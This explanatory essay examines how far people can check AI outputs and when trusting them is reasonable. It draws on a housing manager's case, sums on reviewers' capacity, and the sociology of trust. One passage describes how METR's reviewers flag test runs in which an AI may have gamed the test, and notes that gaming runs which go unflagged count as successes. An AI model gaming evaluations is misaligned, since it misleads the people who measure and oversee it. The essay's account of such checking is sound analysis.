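# Trust in AI outputs and the limits of human checking

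## What has to be checked, and why can it not all be checked?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems write reports and computer code, make images and recommend decisions faster than people can check the results. Users must therefore decide how much to check before acting. Sociologists studied the general problem long before such systems existed, because people have always depended on things they could not verify. Economists and psychologists have since studied when checking is worth the effort and how well people do it.

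Suppose that one morning a manager at a housing association, a non-profit landlord, receives a sixty-page report that an AI system compiled overnight. It covers thirty tenants who are behind on their rent and recommends a reminder, a repayment plan or a legal notice for each. The letters must go out by five o'clock that day. Checking one tenant's pages properly against the rent ledger and correspondence takes her twenty minutes, so checking all thirty would take ten hours, which she does not have. Some letters will therefore be based on pages that nobody has checked.

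Her report is an *output*, which here means anything an AI system produces that someone may act on: a text, an image, code, a recommendation, a decision, or an action the system takes by itself. *Checking*, or verification, is the work of finding out whether an output is correct, authentic or acceptable. It can happen before or after someone acts on the output. The manager could go through the files next week and withdraw the letters that were wrong, but the tenants will already have opened them. *Checking capacity* is the number of outputs that a person or institution can check to a given standard in a given time, which for the manager is three tenants an hour.

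### Relying and trusting

*Reliance* means acting on an output, whatever one believes or feels about its source. *Trust* means choosing to act on expectations about another party despite the risk of harm if those expectations are wrong. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann explained trust as a way of coping with more possibilities than anyone can take into account. Reliance and trust usually occur together, but one can exist without the other.

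The manager can rely on the report without trusting it. Suppose she caught the same system inventing a payment last month and has distrusted it since, but her director orders her to send the letters anyway. She sends them because she was told to, not because she expects the figures to be right. Or suppose she gives the company behind the system every tenant's bank details, expecting it to keep them safe, but ignores the system's recommendations and decides each case from the ledger. She has trusted the company, since a leak would hurt her and her tenants, but she has not relied on any of the system's outputs.

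Checking does not measure distrust. *Alignment Debt* (Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys, 2025) surveyed 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria and explicitly treated checking as a way of coping with poor outputs, not as a proxy for trust. Among users who had trouble with unreliable or locally irrelevant answers, 91.5% said they verified outputs, against 80.8% of the rest. These users kept using the systems while checking them. The figures are self-reported, and people may well overstate their own diligence. The paper also points out that checking takes more than spare time. It is harder where mobile data is expensive, connections drop and local reference works are scarce.

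*Human oversight* means that an organisation assigns a person to monitor an AI system and gives that person the power to correct or stop it. The housing association has human oversight, at least formally, because the manager may strike out any letter, but the arrangement does not give her the ten hours she would need to check them.

### Correct, authentic, acceptable

When she does open a tenant's file, she could be looking for any of three things, and each calls for different evidence.

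She may want to know whether the page is correct. If it puts the arrears at £2,140, she can check that against the ledger with some bookkeeping skill. But the page also contains a forecast that this tenant will not catch up within a year, which she can't check against a ledger. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, lists what it takes to check claims of this harder sort in a scientific paper. The reader has to identify the central claims, find the evidence for each, recover the assumptions (including those the author never wrote down), test whether the evidence supports the claims, judge whether the method suits the question, and keep track of the limitations. Every reader who wants to be sure has to repeat this work. Ma thinks it often takes more effort than judging whether a result is new or important, because a reader can form a first opinion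 on novelty from an abstract and some knowledge of the field, but has to follow the whole chain of reasoning to judge validity.

She may want to know whether the material is authentic, meaning who made it and from what. The file contains a doctor's letter explaining that the tenant spent March in hospital. She will learn little about whether a doctor wrote it by rereading it, however closely. She has to ring the surgery, or trace the file back to whoever uploaded it. Authenticity depends on an item's history, and most of the evidence for that history lies outside the item. Authenticity is also independent of correctness, since a forged letter can give the true dates of a real hospital stay and a genuine one can get them wrong. The same question applies to the material behind AI-written pages. Ma wants reviewers to screen for newer faults that include invented citations and results that did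 not come from the stated procedure. In the manager's case, the summary of a phone call with the tenant may come from the recording, or the system may have filled a gap with something plausible.

Even if the figures are right and the letter is genuine, someone must still judge whether the association should send a legal notice to a woman who has just come out of hospital. Whether an output is acceptable as a decision about someone depends on the rules that apply, the reasons behind the recommendation and what the tenant would say if asked. This takes legal and moral judgment, and the person making it also needs the authority to decide, which an accountant who has verified every figure in the file does not have. An accurate forecast can still be a bad ground for action, for instance if it rests on the neighbourhood the tenant comes from. Two competent people may also agree on all the facts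 and still disagree about sending the notice, which does not happen with a sum in a ledger.

### The arithmetic of capacity

Now give the association a review office with five reviewers, each of whom has six hours a day for checking. Together they have 1,800 minutes. At 20 minutes an item, their capacity is

1,800 ÷ 20 = 90 items a day.

If 400 items arrive each day, they can check 90 of them properly (22.5%) and leave 310 unchecked, or they can spread the time evenly and give each item 4.5 minutes. If they keep each day's 310 for later, the backlog reaches 1,550 by the end of a five-day week, which is more than seventeen days' work at their present rate.

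Ma states that a scientific community's filters work only while the effort of checking one item, multiplied by the number of items, stays within the community's collective capacity. By the same calculation, the office would need 8,000 minutes to check 400 items at 20 minutes each, but it has only 1,800. Twenty minutes may also be an underestimate. If ringing the surgery to authenticate a letter adds 15 minutes to each item, the number of items the office can check drops from 90 to 51.

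Hiring would help, but the association would need 23 reviewers instead of five, and more the next time the volume rose. If it doesn't hire them, it has four possible responses.

The office can check fewer items. It might use its 90 full checks on the cases where a mistake would do most harm, which means weighing the effort a check takes against the harm an error would do. Or it might pick the 90 at random. If nine of them turn out to be wrong, the office can expect about 31 errors among the 310 unchecked items, but it won't know which ones they are.

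It can check less thoroughly. Four and a half minutes are enough to notice a misspelt name or a column that does not add up, but not to ring a surgery. Quick checks work especially poorly for AI outputs because they mostly test plausibility, which, as Ma observes, is what such systems generate.

An institution with too much to check can accept less, either by capping submissions or by requiring that someone else vet them first. In October 2025, the computer science section of arXiv, an online repository where researchers post papers, began requiring survey articles to pass peer review elsewhere before it would accept them. Ma links the change to how easily AI now produces papers that contain no new research. The articles still have to be checked, but journals and conferences now do that work.

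The office could instead change how checking is done, so that each item takes less time at the same standard. To cover all 400 items, it would have to cut a full check from 20 minutes to 4.5. The shallow version also takes 4.5 minutes per item, but here the reviewer would have to establish as much in that time as a full check does now. Linking every figure in the report to its line in the ledger would achieve some of that saving. Ma proposes a similar aid for science, a map of claims, evidence and assumptions that accompanies the paper so that reviewers need not reconstruct the argument from prose.

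METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes evaluations of roughly 1,000 test runs each in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Language models and keyword searches flag runs in which the AI may have gamed the test, staff flag others by hand, and several human reviewers then go through the flagged runs. The reviewers don't have to read most of the runs, but a run that gamed the test without being flagged will probably count as a success. Even with this filtering, an evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, although the runs should in theory take about a day.

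### How much arrives, and how long it is

The 400 items are invented, and real volumes are harder to picture. Google's API traffic, the text that passes between its models and other companies' software, had reached nearly 32 billion tokens a minute by late October 2026, up 40% in three months, according to *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026). A token is a fragment of text, on average about three-quarters of an English word. Much of this traffic is material that customers send in, and much of the rest goes straight into other programs. If just one per cent of it were text for a person to read, that would still be 240 million words a minute, enough to keep a million people reading without a break, before they checked any of it.

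Individual pieces of work have also grown longer. METR tracks this with the time horizon, which is the length of task at which it expects an AI agent (a system that carries out a task over many steps) to succeed half the time. METR measures length by the hours a human expert would need. An agent that succeeds usually finishes several times faster than the expert would, so a checker who redid the work to verify it would need much longer than the agent took.

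METR has had trouble measuring the newest models. By May 2026 it was warning that its tasks were too short for reliable readings above 16 hours. In June METR (2026) ran Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit, though it judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. By November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were describing these abilities as "getting harder to measure" in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026), citing the news site The Information, put METR's new figure for models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a working week, with a doubling every 3.6 months, or roughly a tenfold increase a year.

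A working week is probably too high a figure for ordinary work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that OpenAI's agents complete without help 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours, and fail at 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of trained models. The technology writer Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared task lengths at a stricter standard of 80% success. His estimates extrapolated from METR's benchmark were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal measurement and 41 times longer than Google's measurement. He attributes much of the gap to selection, because benchmarks favour tasks that a machine can mark right or wrong, and real work is messier.

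Developers can train a model by trial and error on coding and mathematics because software can mark the answers automatically, and the gains there have been large. Results are weaker where nobody can score the answer quickly. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff judged none of the designs useful. The impressive task lengths therefore come mostly from work that is easy to check. The manager's work with thirty tenants is not like that, and neither is much other office work. Even at OpenAI, where agents now handle some well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, people still "judge which ideas and results to pursue" (OpenAI, *Research acceleration*, September 2026).

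### Scarce attention

The American social scientist Herbert Simon argued in 1971 that information consumes its recipients' attention, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Most of the cost of information therefore falls on the recipient. Simon used to suggest that his friends work out what their newspaper cost them, including the time they spent reading it. Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) reprints the main passages from 1971.

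Simon saw this as a problem of organisation as much as of individual willpower, and management scholars have treated it the same way. *Attention and Organizations*, by Jonaityte and Warglien, starts from the same passage and then discusses how firms steer attention through means such as control systems and incentives. Somebody else designed the process that gave the manager thirty recommendations on the day the letters were due.

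Simon also proposed a test for any new information system, whether a computer or a department. Such a system reduces the load on everyone else only if it takes in more information than it puts out. The system that wrote the overnight report took in years of ledgers and letters and put out sixty pages. But the manager has to reopen the ledgers and letters to check those pages, so the report saves her that work only for the tenants whose files she doesn't reopen.

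## How does trust let people act when they cannot know enough?

The overnight report saves the housing manager work only when she doesn't open a tenant's file, and she must then decide about that tenant without knowing whether the report is right. Luhmann (German, 1927–1998) thought people are in this position most of the time. He set out his account of trust in a short 1968 book, *Vertrauen* (Trust), which appeared in English in 1979 as the first half of *Trust and Power*. He returned to the subject in a 1988 essay on how trust differs from confidence.

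### More futures than anyone can consider

Luhmann's *Trust and Power* begins with a person who trusts nothing. He could not even get up in the morning, because he would have no grounds for ruling out anything that might happen. He could not take precautions either. Locking the door helps only someone who trusts the lock, so even distrust of one thing depends on trust in another.

Complexity would paralyse him. Luhmann uses the word to mean that the world holds more possibilities than anyone can respond to. Animals face complexity too, but people know that they face it and that they have to choose. Other people add to it, because each sees the world from a different position and may do something nobody foresaw. The manager's thirty tenants might pay, move out, fall ill or stop opening their post, and any letter she sends may change what they do.

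Christian Morgner and Michael King, who edited Luhmann (2017), *Trust and Power*, explain the role of time through his distinction between the future as it looks now and the present that will eventually arrive. Today the manager can imagine a dozen futures for each tenant. In a month she will know which one happened, but the letters are due at five o'clock. If she waited until she was certain, it would be too late to act.

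Trust lets a manager act on an AI system's report of tenants' arrears before she knows whether it is correct. Luhmann writes that people who trust "prune the future", meaning that they ignore some possibilities and act as though only the rest could happen. Their information doesn't justify ruling those possibilities out, and trust doesn't change what will happen. If the system got a tenant's arrears wrong, the figure is still wrong after the manager decides to trust the report.

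Esposito (2024), in *The Dilemma of Trust in the Risk Society*, takes from Luhmann the idea of "controlled indifference". People who trust know enough to leave the details to somebody else, but they still watch for signs that their trust is misplaced instead of checking each fact. The manager has time for other work because she does not open the ledger for every tenant, but she can stop relying on the report if two tenants call with proof that they have paid.

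### Why distrust costs more

Luhmann studied social arrangements by treating each one as a solution to a problem and asking what else could solve it. Distrust is one alternative to trust for dealing with complexity. A manager who distrusts the report can set aside all sixty pages and work from the ledger alone. She no longer has to wonder which recommendations are sound, which may be a relief.

But she now has fewer options. If she has six hours left and each tenant takes twenty minutes, she can deal with eighteen of the thirty. She also needs the ledger to be right, because she has discarded the one document that might have shown her a mistake in it. People who distrust accept few sources and have to rely heavily on each. Luhmann writes, in Esposito's translation, that they "become more dependent on less information".

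Distrust closes off more possibilities than trust does, but it can still be the better choice in a particular case. If half the recommendations are wrong, a manager who deals correctly with eighteen tenants and leaves twelve for tomorrow has done better than one who sends thirty letters on time. Luhmann compares how much trust and distrust allow people to do. To judge which would lead to fewer mistakes, the manager needs to know something about the report.

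### Familiarity, confidence and trust

The book uses "trust" for everything from getting out of bed to lending money. Luhmann's *Familiarity, Confidence, Trust* (2000, the electronic edition of the 1988 essay) distinguishes the three attitudes named in its title.

Familiarity is the background people take for granted. Nobody decides to be familiar with stairs or rent ledgers, but people can only place trust within a world they already find familiar. Luhmann thinks the printing press changed this background because it stored huge amounts of knowledge that some people would know and use but most would never learn. The manager is familiar with ledgers, but she could spend her whole career unfamiliar with how the system reads them.

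Confidence is the normal attitude towards things that could go wrong. People go for a Sunday walk without expecting a car to leave the road and hit them, partly because this is unlikely and partly because they wouldn't know what else to do. Trust, by contrast, requires a choice. Someone who buys a used car or leaves a babysitter alone with the children could have chosen not to, but would then have gone without the car or the evening out.

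Luhmann offers two tests for telling confidence from trust: whether the person considered an alternative, and whom the person blames when things go wrong. Someone who had confidence blames the driver, the government or bad luck, while someone who trusted has to consider that the choice was a mistake, and may regret it. Both tests rest on his distinction between danger, which comes from outside, and risk, which results from a person's own decision. This distinction doesn't depend on how likely the harm is, so even a one-in-a-million harm is a risk if it follows from one's own decision.

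The possibility of regret also separates trust from hope. A hopeful person only wishes for a good outcome. Esposito explains that a person who trusts has made a decision that depends on what someone else does, and has taken into account, at least vaguely, that it may turn out badly.

### A contract and an insurance claim

A freelance illustrator receives a twelve-page contract from a publisher. She could pay a solicitor, read it herself with a legal guide, or turn the job down, but she pastes it into a chatbot and asks whether anything is unusual. The chatbot replies that the terms are standard. She signs, and a year later discovers she has given up the right to reuse her own drawings. She tells a friend she should have paid for the solicitor.

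This is trust by both tests, because she chose among alternatives she knew of and afterwards regrets her choice. She is probably angry with the chatbot's maker too, and she can blame both the maker and herself. Luhmann claims only that she can't avoid asking whether she should have acted differently.

A man whose kitchen has flooded sends his insurer photographs and a plumber's bill. The insurer uses an AI system to score every claim for likely fraud. His claim gets a high score, and the insurer withholds payment for eight weeks while an investigator looks into it. Nobody asked him whether he wanted a machine to score his claim. He learns of the score only when he complains, and he blames the insurer.

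He had confidence that the insurer would handle his claim properly, and he considered no alternative because he had none once the water was on the floor. He did not trust the scoring system, because he had no decision to make about it. If both people answered the same survey question about how far they "trust AI", they would be describing two different relations.

Either person could move between confidence and trust. Luhmann observes that confidence can turn into trust once people see a way to avoid the relation, and that trust can revert to confidence when they conclude that their choice makes no difference. His example is elections, which to some extent turn confidence in politicians into trust, at least among those whose party wins. If the insurer let claimants opt for a human assessor, the man would have to decide, and he might blame himself for a bad result. The illustrator could move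 from trust to confidence. After her fiftieth contract, she may paste in the text without thinking of a solicitor, and if publishers come to expect an answer within the hour, she may have no time to consult one.

A choice that exists only in the small print does not turn confidence into trust. Suppose the insurer mentions the scoring in its terms and the man ticked the box without reading them. He had an alternative on paper, which the company's lawyers may well describe as a choice, but he never considered it and still blames the company. Luhmann bases the distinction on how people see their situation, so he would call this confidence.

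### How lost confidence and lost trust feed each other

According to Luhmann, people who lose confidence behave differently from people who lose trust. A person who has lost confidence in a system he can't leave feels alienated from it. He complains, or withdraws into a smaller circle where he feels at home, but he still takes part in the system. A person who loses trust holds back from acting, so she doesn't invest, or she puts off seeing a doctor.

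A loss of confidence and a loss of trust can each lead to the other. Luhmann gives the example of wealthy Brazilians who invest in unneeded apartment buildings for other wealthy Brazilians instead of in industry. They lack confidence in the economy, so they avoid investments that require trust. Industry then goes without capital, which gives people even less reason to have confidence in the economy.

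The same thing could happen in the insurance case. Suppose policyholders hear that the scoring is unfair. They can't avoid being scored, but they can decide what to tell the insurer, and some begin to leave out details they fear will count against them. The system then has less information and makes more mistakes, so more people hear that it is unfair.

Luhmann did not think that losing confidence automatically leads people to withdraw trust. He pointed to studies in which people who disliked bureaucracy or big companies in general reported good experiences with their own bank or doctor. Secure legal rights also help, because people whom the law protects can take more chances with others.

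*Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, a 1981–82 paper by the American sociologist James Coleman, presents surveys that asked American adults how much confidence they had in the people running nine institutions, among them medicine, Congress and major companies. Between 1966 and about 1976, the share answering "a great deal" fell for seven of the nine, rose for television news and stayed roughly level for the press. Luhmann's circle would also require people to stop investing or seeing doctors, and the graph does not show whether they did. Respondents can report less confidence without changing what they do. Coleman himself asked whether the decline had consequences or was "merely a curiosity".

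More information will not necessarily stop the circle. Esposito argues that learning more about a decision tends to show people more ways it could go wrong, which makes trusting look riskier. *The Importance of Distrust in AI* (Peters and Visser, 2023) cites a review of studies that tested whether explaining an AI system's outputs raises users' trust. Some found that it did, some found no effect, and others found that trust fell. Trust may have fallen because the explanations exposed faults that users would otherwise have missed.

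### The step beyond the evidence

Luhmann says that trust goes beyond the available information, as Georg Simmel, a German sociologist of the generation before the First World War, had noticed earlier. Simmel wrote that society would disintegrate without the general trust people have in each other, a remark that Barbalet (2019), in *The Experience of Trust*, calls frequently quoted. He placed trust between knowledge and ignorance, because trust is unnecessary when we know everything about a person and has no basis when we know nothing. *Trust in the face of uncertainty*, an interview study, describes this trust as a hypothesis that people know enough to act on but too little to be certain of.

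A farmer believes that his crops will grow because they have grown before, and Simmel regarded this as a weak kind of inductive knowledge. He thought that trust in a person contained something more, which he found hard to describe and compared to religious faith.

The sociologist Guido Möllering made this extra element the centre of his theory. In *The Nature of Trust*, Möllering (2001) argues from Simmel's texts that people's grounds for trusting explain their trust much less well than researchers commonly assume. In *The Leap of Faith*, Möllering (2006) sorts those grounds into reason, routine and reflexivity. Reflexivity here is a gradual process in which each good experience encourages a slightly bolder step. The illustrator might have all three grounds: the chatbot found a real problem in an earlier contract, most illustrators she knows use it, and she began with one-page agreements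 before giving it anything longer. She still cannot know from these grounds whether it has understood the clause about reuse in the contract on her desk.

To sign, she has to treat that open question as if it were already settled in her favour. Möllering calls this suspension, which means setting the uncertainty aside and acting while still aware of it.

Möllering's main example is a study by Debra Meyerson, Karl Weick and Roderick Kramer of temporary teams such as film crews, in which specialists who have never met begin working together as if they trusted each other. He considers the usual explanations for this and finds that each leaves some doubt. The crew members share an interest in the film's success, but someone might still be tempted to put their own interests first. Everybody knows what a camera operator does, but not whether this one is any good. Crew members quickly gain experience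 of each other on a busy set, but somebody has to take the first step before they have any. He argues that if these explanations removed all doubt, nobody would need to trust.

Suspension is easier to recognise than to explain. Möllering suggests it could be a useful fiction, "bracketing" (putting a doubt out of mind for a while), or an act of will, as in the philosopher William James's defence of choosing to believe. These are different mental processes. An illustrator who has forgotten her doubt, for example, is in a different state from one who has overruled it. Möllering also identifies suspension as whatever lets people trust when their reasons are not enough. Since reasons are almost never enough on their own, it is hard to think of a case of trust that would count against the idea.

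### Trust as a bet

Coleman argued that a person deciding whether to trust weighs the same things as a person deciding whether to place a bet, so he saw no need for a leap of faith.

His best-known example comes from Joseph Wechsberg's book on merchant bankers. Late one Friday afternoon, a Norwegian shipowner rang Hambros, a bank in London. An Amsterdam shipyard would not release his ship without £200,000 in cash, and a weekend's delay would cost him at least £20,000. Hambros's Norwegian manager sent a telex to a bank in Amsterdam, and within three minutes had confirmation that the yard could draw on the money. Nobody signed anything, and the manager relied only on his opinion of the shipowner's honesty and ability to repay.

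Coleman reduces the decision to three quantities. Let *p* be the probability that the other party proves trustworthy, *G* the gain if so, and *L* the loss if not. Ignoring any taste for or against risk, one should trust if the expected gain exceeds the expected loss:

*pG* > (1 − *p*)*L*

Rearranging gives the lowest probability at which trusting pays:

*p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*)

Suppose a sound review by the chatbot saves the illustrator a £200 solicitor's fee, and a missed clause would leave her £1,000 worse off. Then *G* is £200 and *L* is £1,000, so *p* must exceed 1,000/1,200, or about 0.83. If the chatbot gets contracts like hers right nine times in ten, her expected gain is £180 and her expected loss is £100, so she should use it. If it gets them right eight times in ten, her expected gain is £160 and her expected loss is £200, so she should pay the solicitor. If a missed clause could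 cost her £10,000, *p* would have to exceed about 0.98.

This rule explains choices that describing trust as a leap leaves vague. A person can reasonably trust the same chatbot with a gym membership but not with a mortgage, even if it is equally reliable on both, because they would lose more if it were wrong about the mortgage. The rule also explains why people look for information before they trust. Coleman says they want to move their estimate of *p* well above or below the threshold so that they can be sure of the decision. The value of that information to them depends on what it takes to get it.

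Under this rule, a large potential loss doesn't prevent anyone from calculating whether to trust. The threshold is one half when *L* equals *G*, and it rises as *L* grows beyond *G*. This weakens the claim in Luhmann's essay that trust is possible only where the potential damage may be greater than the advantage sought, because otherwise the choice would be a matter of rational calculation.

A better place to draw the line is at *p*. Coleman concedes that it is often the least known of the three quantities, and the Hambros manager described his decision as an equation with one unknown, whether it would work out. If the illustrator can say only that the chatbot is right somewhere between 70% and 95% of the time, then under the rule she should use it at the top of that range and avoid it at the bottom, but she still has to decide whether to sign. Luhmann's claim that trust begins where calculation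 does not settle the matter is most convincing here. Möllering likewise holds that nobody needs to speak of trust when the alternatives and their expected values are clear.

Many economists would answer that she always has a *p*. Furlong, in *The Conceptualization of 'Trust' in Economic Thought*, traces this view to the assumption that people can attach a subjective probability to any future event. If pressed for a number, she might say 0.85, and under the rule she would go ahead. But 0.85 is only just above the threshold, and her expected gain of two (£20) would depend on a guess. The formula gives the same result whether she guessed the 0.85 or calculated it from a thousand tested contracts.

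### Is calculated trust still trust?

The economist Oliver Williamson accepted Coleman's arithmetic but drew the opposite conclusion. *Calculativeness, Trust, and Economic Organization* (Williamson, 1993) argues that if the banker made a good bet, the bet explains the loan and the word "trust" adds nothing. Hambros knew the shipowner better than any other bank did and stood to gain most from his future business. Williamson called trust based on calculation "a contradiction in terms". He reserved the word "trust" for family, friends and lovers, who make allowances for each other's failures and do not monitor each other or look for a better offer.

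He also worried that when social scientists describe commercial dealings in the language of friendship, they mislead only the innocent, because cynics know better. He thought people would protect themselves better if they saw the hazards in a deal and priced them. The same worry applies to software that its makers advertise as trustworthy. The illustrator who thinks of the chatbot as a loyal adviser is less likely to ask how often it misses a clause.

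Cohen (2014), in *Genuine, non-calculative trust with calculative antecedents*, agrees with Williamson that a bet is not trust, but separates people's reasons for trusting from what they do when they trust. In his account, to trust someone is to rely on that person's commitment. A firm may choose a supplier by weighing its delivery record and then rely on its promise, without a contract or inspections. The firm chose by calculation, but if the supplier breaks its word, the firm has been betrayed and has not just lost a bet. An observer could not tell trust from a bet, because the difference lies in what the firm was relying on. For AI, this definition makes it important whether a chatbot, or only the company that sells it, can make commitments.

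James (2014), in *You can have your trust and calculativeness, too*, argues that someone can calculate and still be vulnerable. The sociologist Lucien Karpik objects that Williamson confuses calculation with judgement. Calculation requires the parties to share a common measure and see the same facts. Otherwise someone has to judge, and a judgement can be well founded without being calculated.

The Hambros case supports these critics more than Williamson allowed. He defined calculating parties as people who know the possible outcomes and their probabilities, but the manager said he didn't know the probability. As Cohen points out, Williamson never worked out the bank's expected return. He assumed that calculation explained the loan, and showed only that this explanation was possible.

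The legal scholar Richard Craswell, whom Karpik quotes, offers a remaining defence of Williamson. He suggested that if people always end up doing what a calculating person would do, an analyst can explain their behaviour as calculation and disregard what they were thinking. That may be good enough for predicting what banks will do, but it is less useful to the illustrator, who has to decide this afternoon and can't learn *p* from a model of her own behaviour.

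How much the idea of trust adds therefore depends on what people know about the system. If an office has tested a scanner on ten thousand invoices and found that it misreads one in fifty, the staff can work out whether to rely on it for similar invoices, and Williamson is right that "trust" would add little. An individual who gives a chatbot an unusual contract rarely knows its error rate for contracts of that kind.

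### Useful trust and deserved trust

Luhmann's account explains how people manage to act, but it gives them no reason to think they have acted well. The illustrator lost her drawings and a colleague who used a better chatbot did not, although both had reduced complexity, signed on the same afternoon and got on with their work.

Peters and Visser apply Luhmann's definition of trust to research on AI. They therefore separate trust, which is the user's attitude, from trustworthiness, which is a property of the system that would justify that attitude. Trustworthiness influences trust but does not determine it. Trust also depends on the user's expertise and personality, on culture, and on the difficulty of the task, and people often trust systems that are not trustworthy.

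They also question the assumption that more trust means less distrust. The most widely used questionnaire on trust in automation has twelve items, five of which measure distrust. Researchers often reverse the scores on those five and add all twelve together. Spain and colleagues analysed the answers statistically and found evidence that trust and distrust are related but separate attitudes. A person can be high on both, using a system for what it does well while watching it for mistakes. The Kenyan and Nigerian users who kept using AI tools similarly reported checking what they got.

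This complicates Luhmann's view that distrust is the more demanding strategy. Peters and Visser cite experiments by Posten and Gino in which distrustful participants remembered more than trusting ones. In one of them, trusting participants were more willing to accept misinformation. Someone who distrusts a single paragraph and looks it up has hardly cut herself off from other information. Luhmann's comparison works best for wholesale distrust, as when the manager throws the report away. Peters and Visser admit, though, that researchers have rarely tested the two-attitude view and have often supported it with common sense instead of data.

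Luhmann's own theory has a similar problem. Morgner and King, who admire it, acknowledge that he describes processes in concepts he invented and offers few explanations that a researcher could try to refute. They say this is one reason sociologists in Britain and the United States have largely ignored him. They defend him by saying that he drew on many empirical studies and that strict methods reveal only a narrow part of social life, but a researcher still could not learn from either point what finding would prove him wrong. Luhmann knew of the difficulty. In his preface of 1967–68 he called the gap between theory and empirical work on trust inevitable "but not unbridgeable", and twenty years later he wrote that a conceptual distinction "is not yet an empirical theory".

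Parts of Luhmann's distinction could still be tested. An insurer could let a randomly chosen half of its claimants pick between the scoring system and a human assessor, and send the rest to the system without asking them. Luhmann's distinction implies that, among claimants whose claims the system wrongly delayed, those who had picked it would blame themselves more often. If both groups blamed only the insurer, he would have been wrong about how choice affects people's expectations.

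## Is trust in AI directed at the machine or at the institutions around it?

When an AI system delayed the claim for the flooded kitchen, the claimant blamed his insurer, not the software. But his reaction doesn't show whether, before the delay, he had been relying on the scoring system, the company that used it, or the authorities that license insurers. Sociologists faced the same question about doctors, banks and airlines long before anyone asked it about AI.

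The British sociologist Anthony Giddens argued in *The Consequences of Modernity* (1990) that people mainly trust systems, and only secondarily the individuals who work in them. He wrote of "expert systems", meaning bodies of technical and professional knowledge that organise people's surroundings, not the early AI programs of the same name. For example, he goes upstairs in his own house without fear, although he knows that it could in principle collapse and knows very little about how the architect and builder designed it. He has less faith in those two people than in the knowledge they applied, which he usually can't check in full.

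Giddens gives several reasons why people accept this. Expert systems usually work, and regulators oversee industries such as aircraft manufacture. Schools teach science as if it were nearly beyond doubt, which leaves pupils with a general respect for technical knowledge. People can also rarely opt out. Someone who objects to fluoride can drink bottled water, but hardly anyone could refuse piped water altogether.

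For this reason, Giddens rejects Luhmann's view that trust requires a person to have considered an alternative. He treats trust as a continuous state and as one kind of confidence. On his account, the man with the flooded kitchen had trusted his insurer for years, whether or not he ever thought about it.

### Meeting the system in person

Most people encounter an expert system through someone who represents it, at what Giddens calls an access point. The representative's manner matters a great deal. Giddens suggests that the calm cheerfulness of cabin crew probably reassures passengers as much as any air safety statistics. Professionals also keep much of their work out of sight, partly because they need to concentrate and partly because they know that patients who saw every mistake on the wards would trust the staff less.

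People can lose trust at access points too. A woman whose heating engineers keep failing may learn to repair the boiler herself. An investor who loses money on a stockbroker's advice may move what is left into a savings account. Others stay, often because they can't leave, and become cynical.

If an organisation puts a chatbot at the access point, customers can learn less from its manner than from a person's. A clerk's evasiveness or a surgeon's nervousness may alert them to a problem, but a chatbot can write in the same assured tone whether its answer is right or wrong. Striano and Zanzotto (2025), in *Trust and Manipulation in Generative AI*, argue that this tone and chatbots' human-like style make users more vulnerable. They also think users have carried over the trust they learned from deterministic machines. Unlike a pocket calculator, which always gives the same answer to the same sum,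 a chatbot may answer the same question differently the next day.

A chatbot's mistakes can also reach more customers than a clerk's. If one clerk in a hundred misunderstands the refund rules, about one customer in a hundred gets bad advice, and those customers can blame the clerk. If a chatbot that serves every customer has the rules wrong, it may mislead everyone who asks about refunds. None of them can easily tell whether the company's rules are at fault or the chatbot has misstated them.

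New York City has a chatbot called MyCity. Smart Cities World's *Trust vs trustworthiness* warns that wrong answers from tools like it could damage trust in local government as well as in AI. This is a forecast rather than a measured effect, but Giddens's account would lead us to expect it, because residents who use the chatbot are dealing with the city.

Keeping a person at the access point doesn't necessarily help. The housing manager is the access point for her thirty tenants, and she may sound sure when one of them rings about a letter. But she has no more expertise in the AI system than they do. Unless she has opened that tenant's file, her confidence is no evidence that the figures are right.

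### Who polices strangers?

Giddens mentions regulators only briefly. The American sociologist Susan Shapiro focused on them in *The Social Control of Impersonal Trust* (Shapiro, 1987). She was responding to her colleague Mark Granovetter's argument that trust in business comes mainly from personal relationships. Shapiro agreed that people prefer to deal with those they know, but asked what happens when they can't.

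She defines trust by people's actions rather than their feelings. A *principal* hands money, authority or responsibility to an *agent*, who acts on the principal's behalf, and the principal expects some uncertain future benefit in return. For example, pension savers are principals and the fund is their agent. Savers use a fund because they lack the knowledge to invest and want to pool their risk with others. But that lack of knowledge, and their distance from the fund, make it easy for the fund to cheat them, and they may not find out for thirty years.

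Principals can protect themselves by keeping their savings at home, spreading them among several agents, dealing only with friends, or writing a contract. But contracts often fail. Nobody can negotiate one with every company that supplies their water, cereal, news and sleeping pills. Car owners hire mechanics because they can't tell a good part from a worn one, and for the same reason they can't specify the repair in a contract. People who leave a will can't check after their death whether the executors followed it.

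Where these methods fail, people rely on what Shapiro calls the guardians of trust, who provide impersonal substitutes. Professional norms take the place of a contract, requiring agents to put the principal's interests first, disclose what they know and do the job competently. Organisations separate duties so that nobody can commit and conceal a fraud alone. Licensing boards vouch for practitioners the client doesn't know, auditors and inspectors watch them at work, and insurers pay when these safeguards fail.

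But the guardians are also agents who know more than the people they protect, work out of their sight and have their own interests. A profession that regulates itself has an inherent conflict of interest. An accounting firm may earn half its revenue from one client, so an honest but damning audit can ruin the auditor. Companies that issue bonds usually pay the agencies that rate them. The president of one rating firm, which charged investors instead, complained that his competitors were "getting paid by the people they grade".

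Honest guardians may still lack the skill to catch managers determined to deceive them. Insurance is itself a promise about the future, and swindlers have exploited this. Shapiro describes investment frauds that reassured cautious investors with "insurance" from companies with names like Fidelity Fiduciary Guaranteed Trust Insurance, which had no assets and often belonged to the swindlers.

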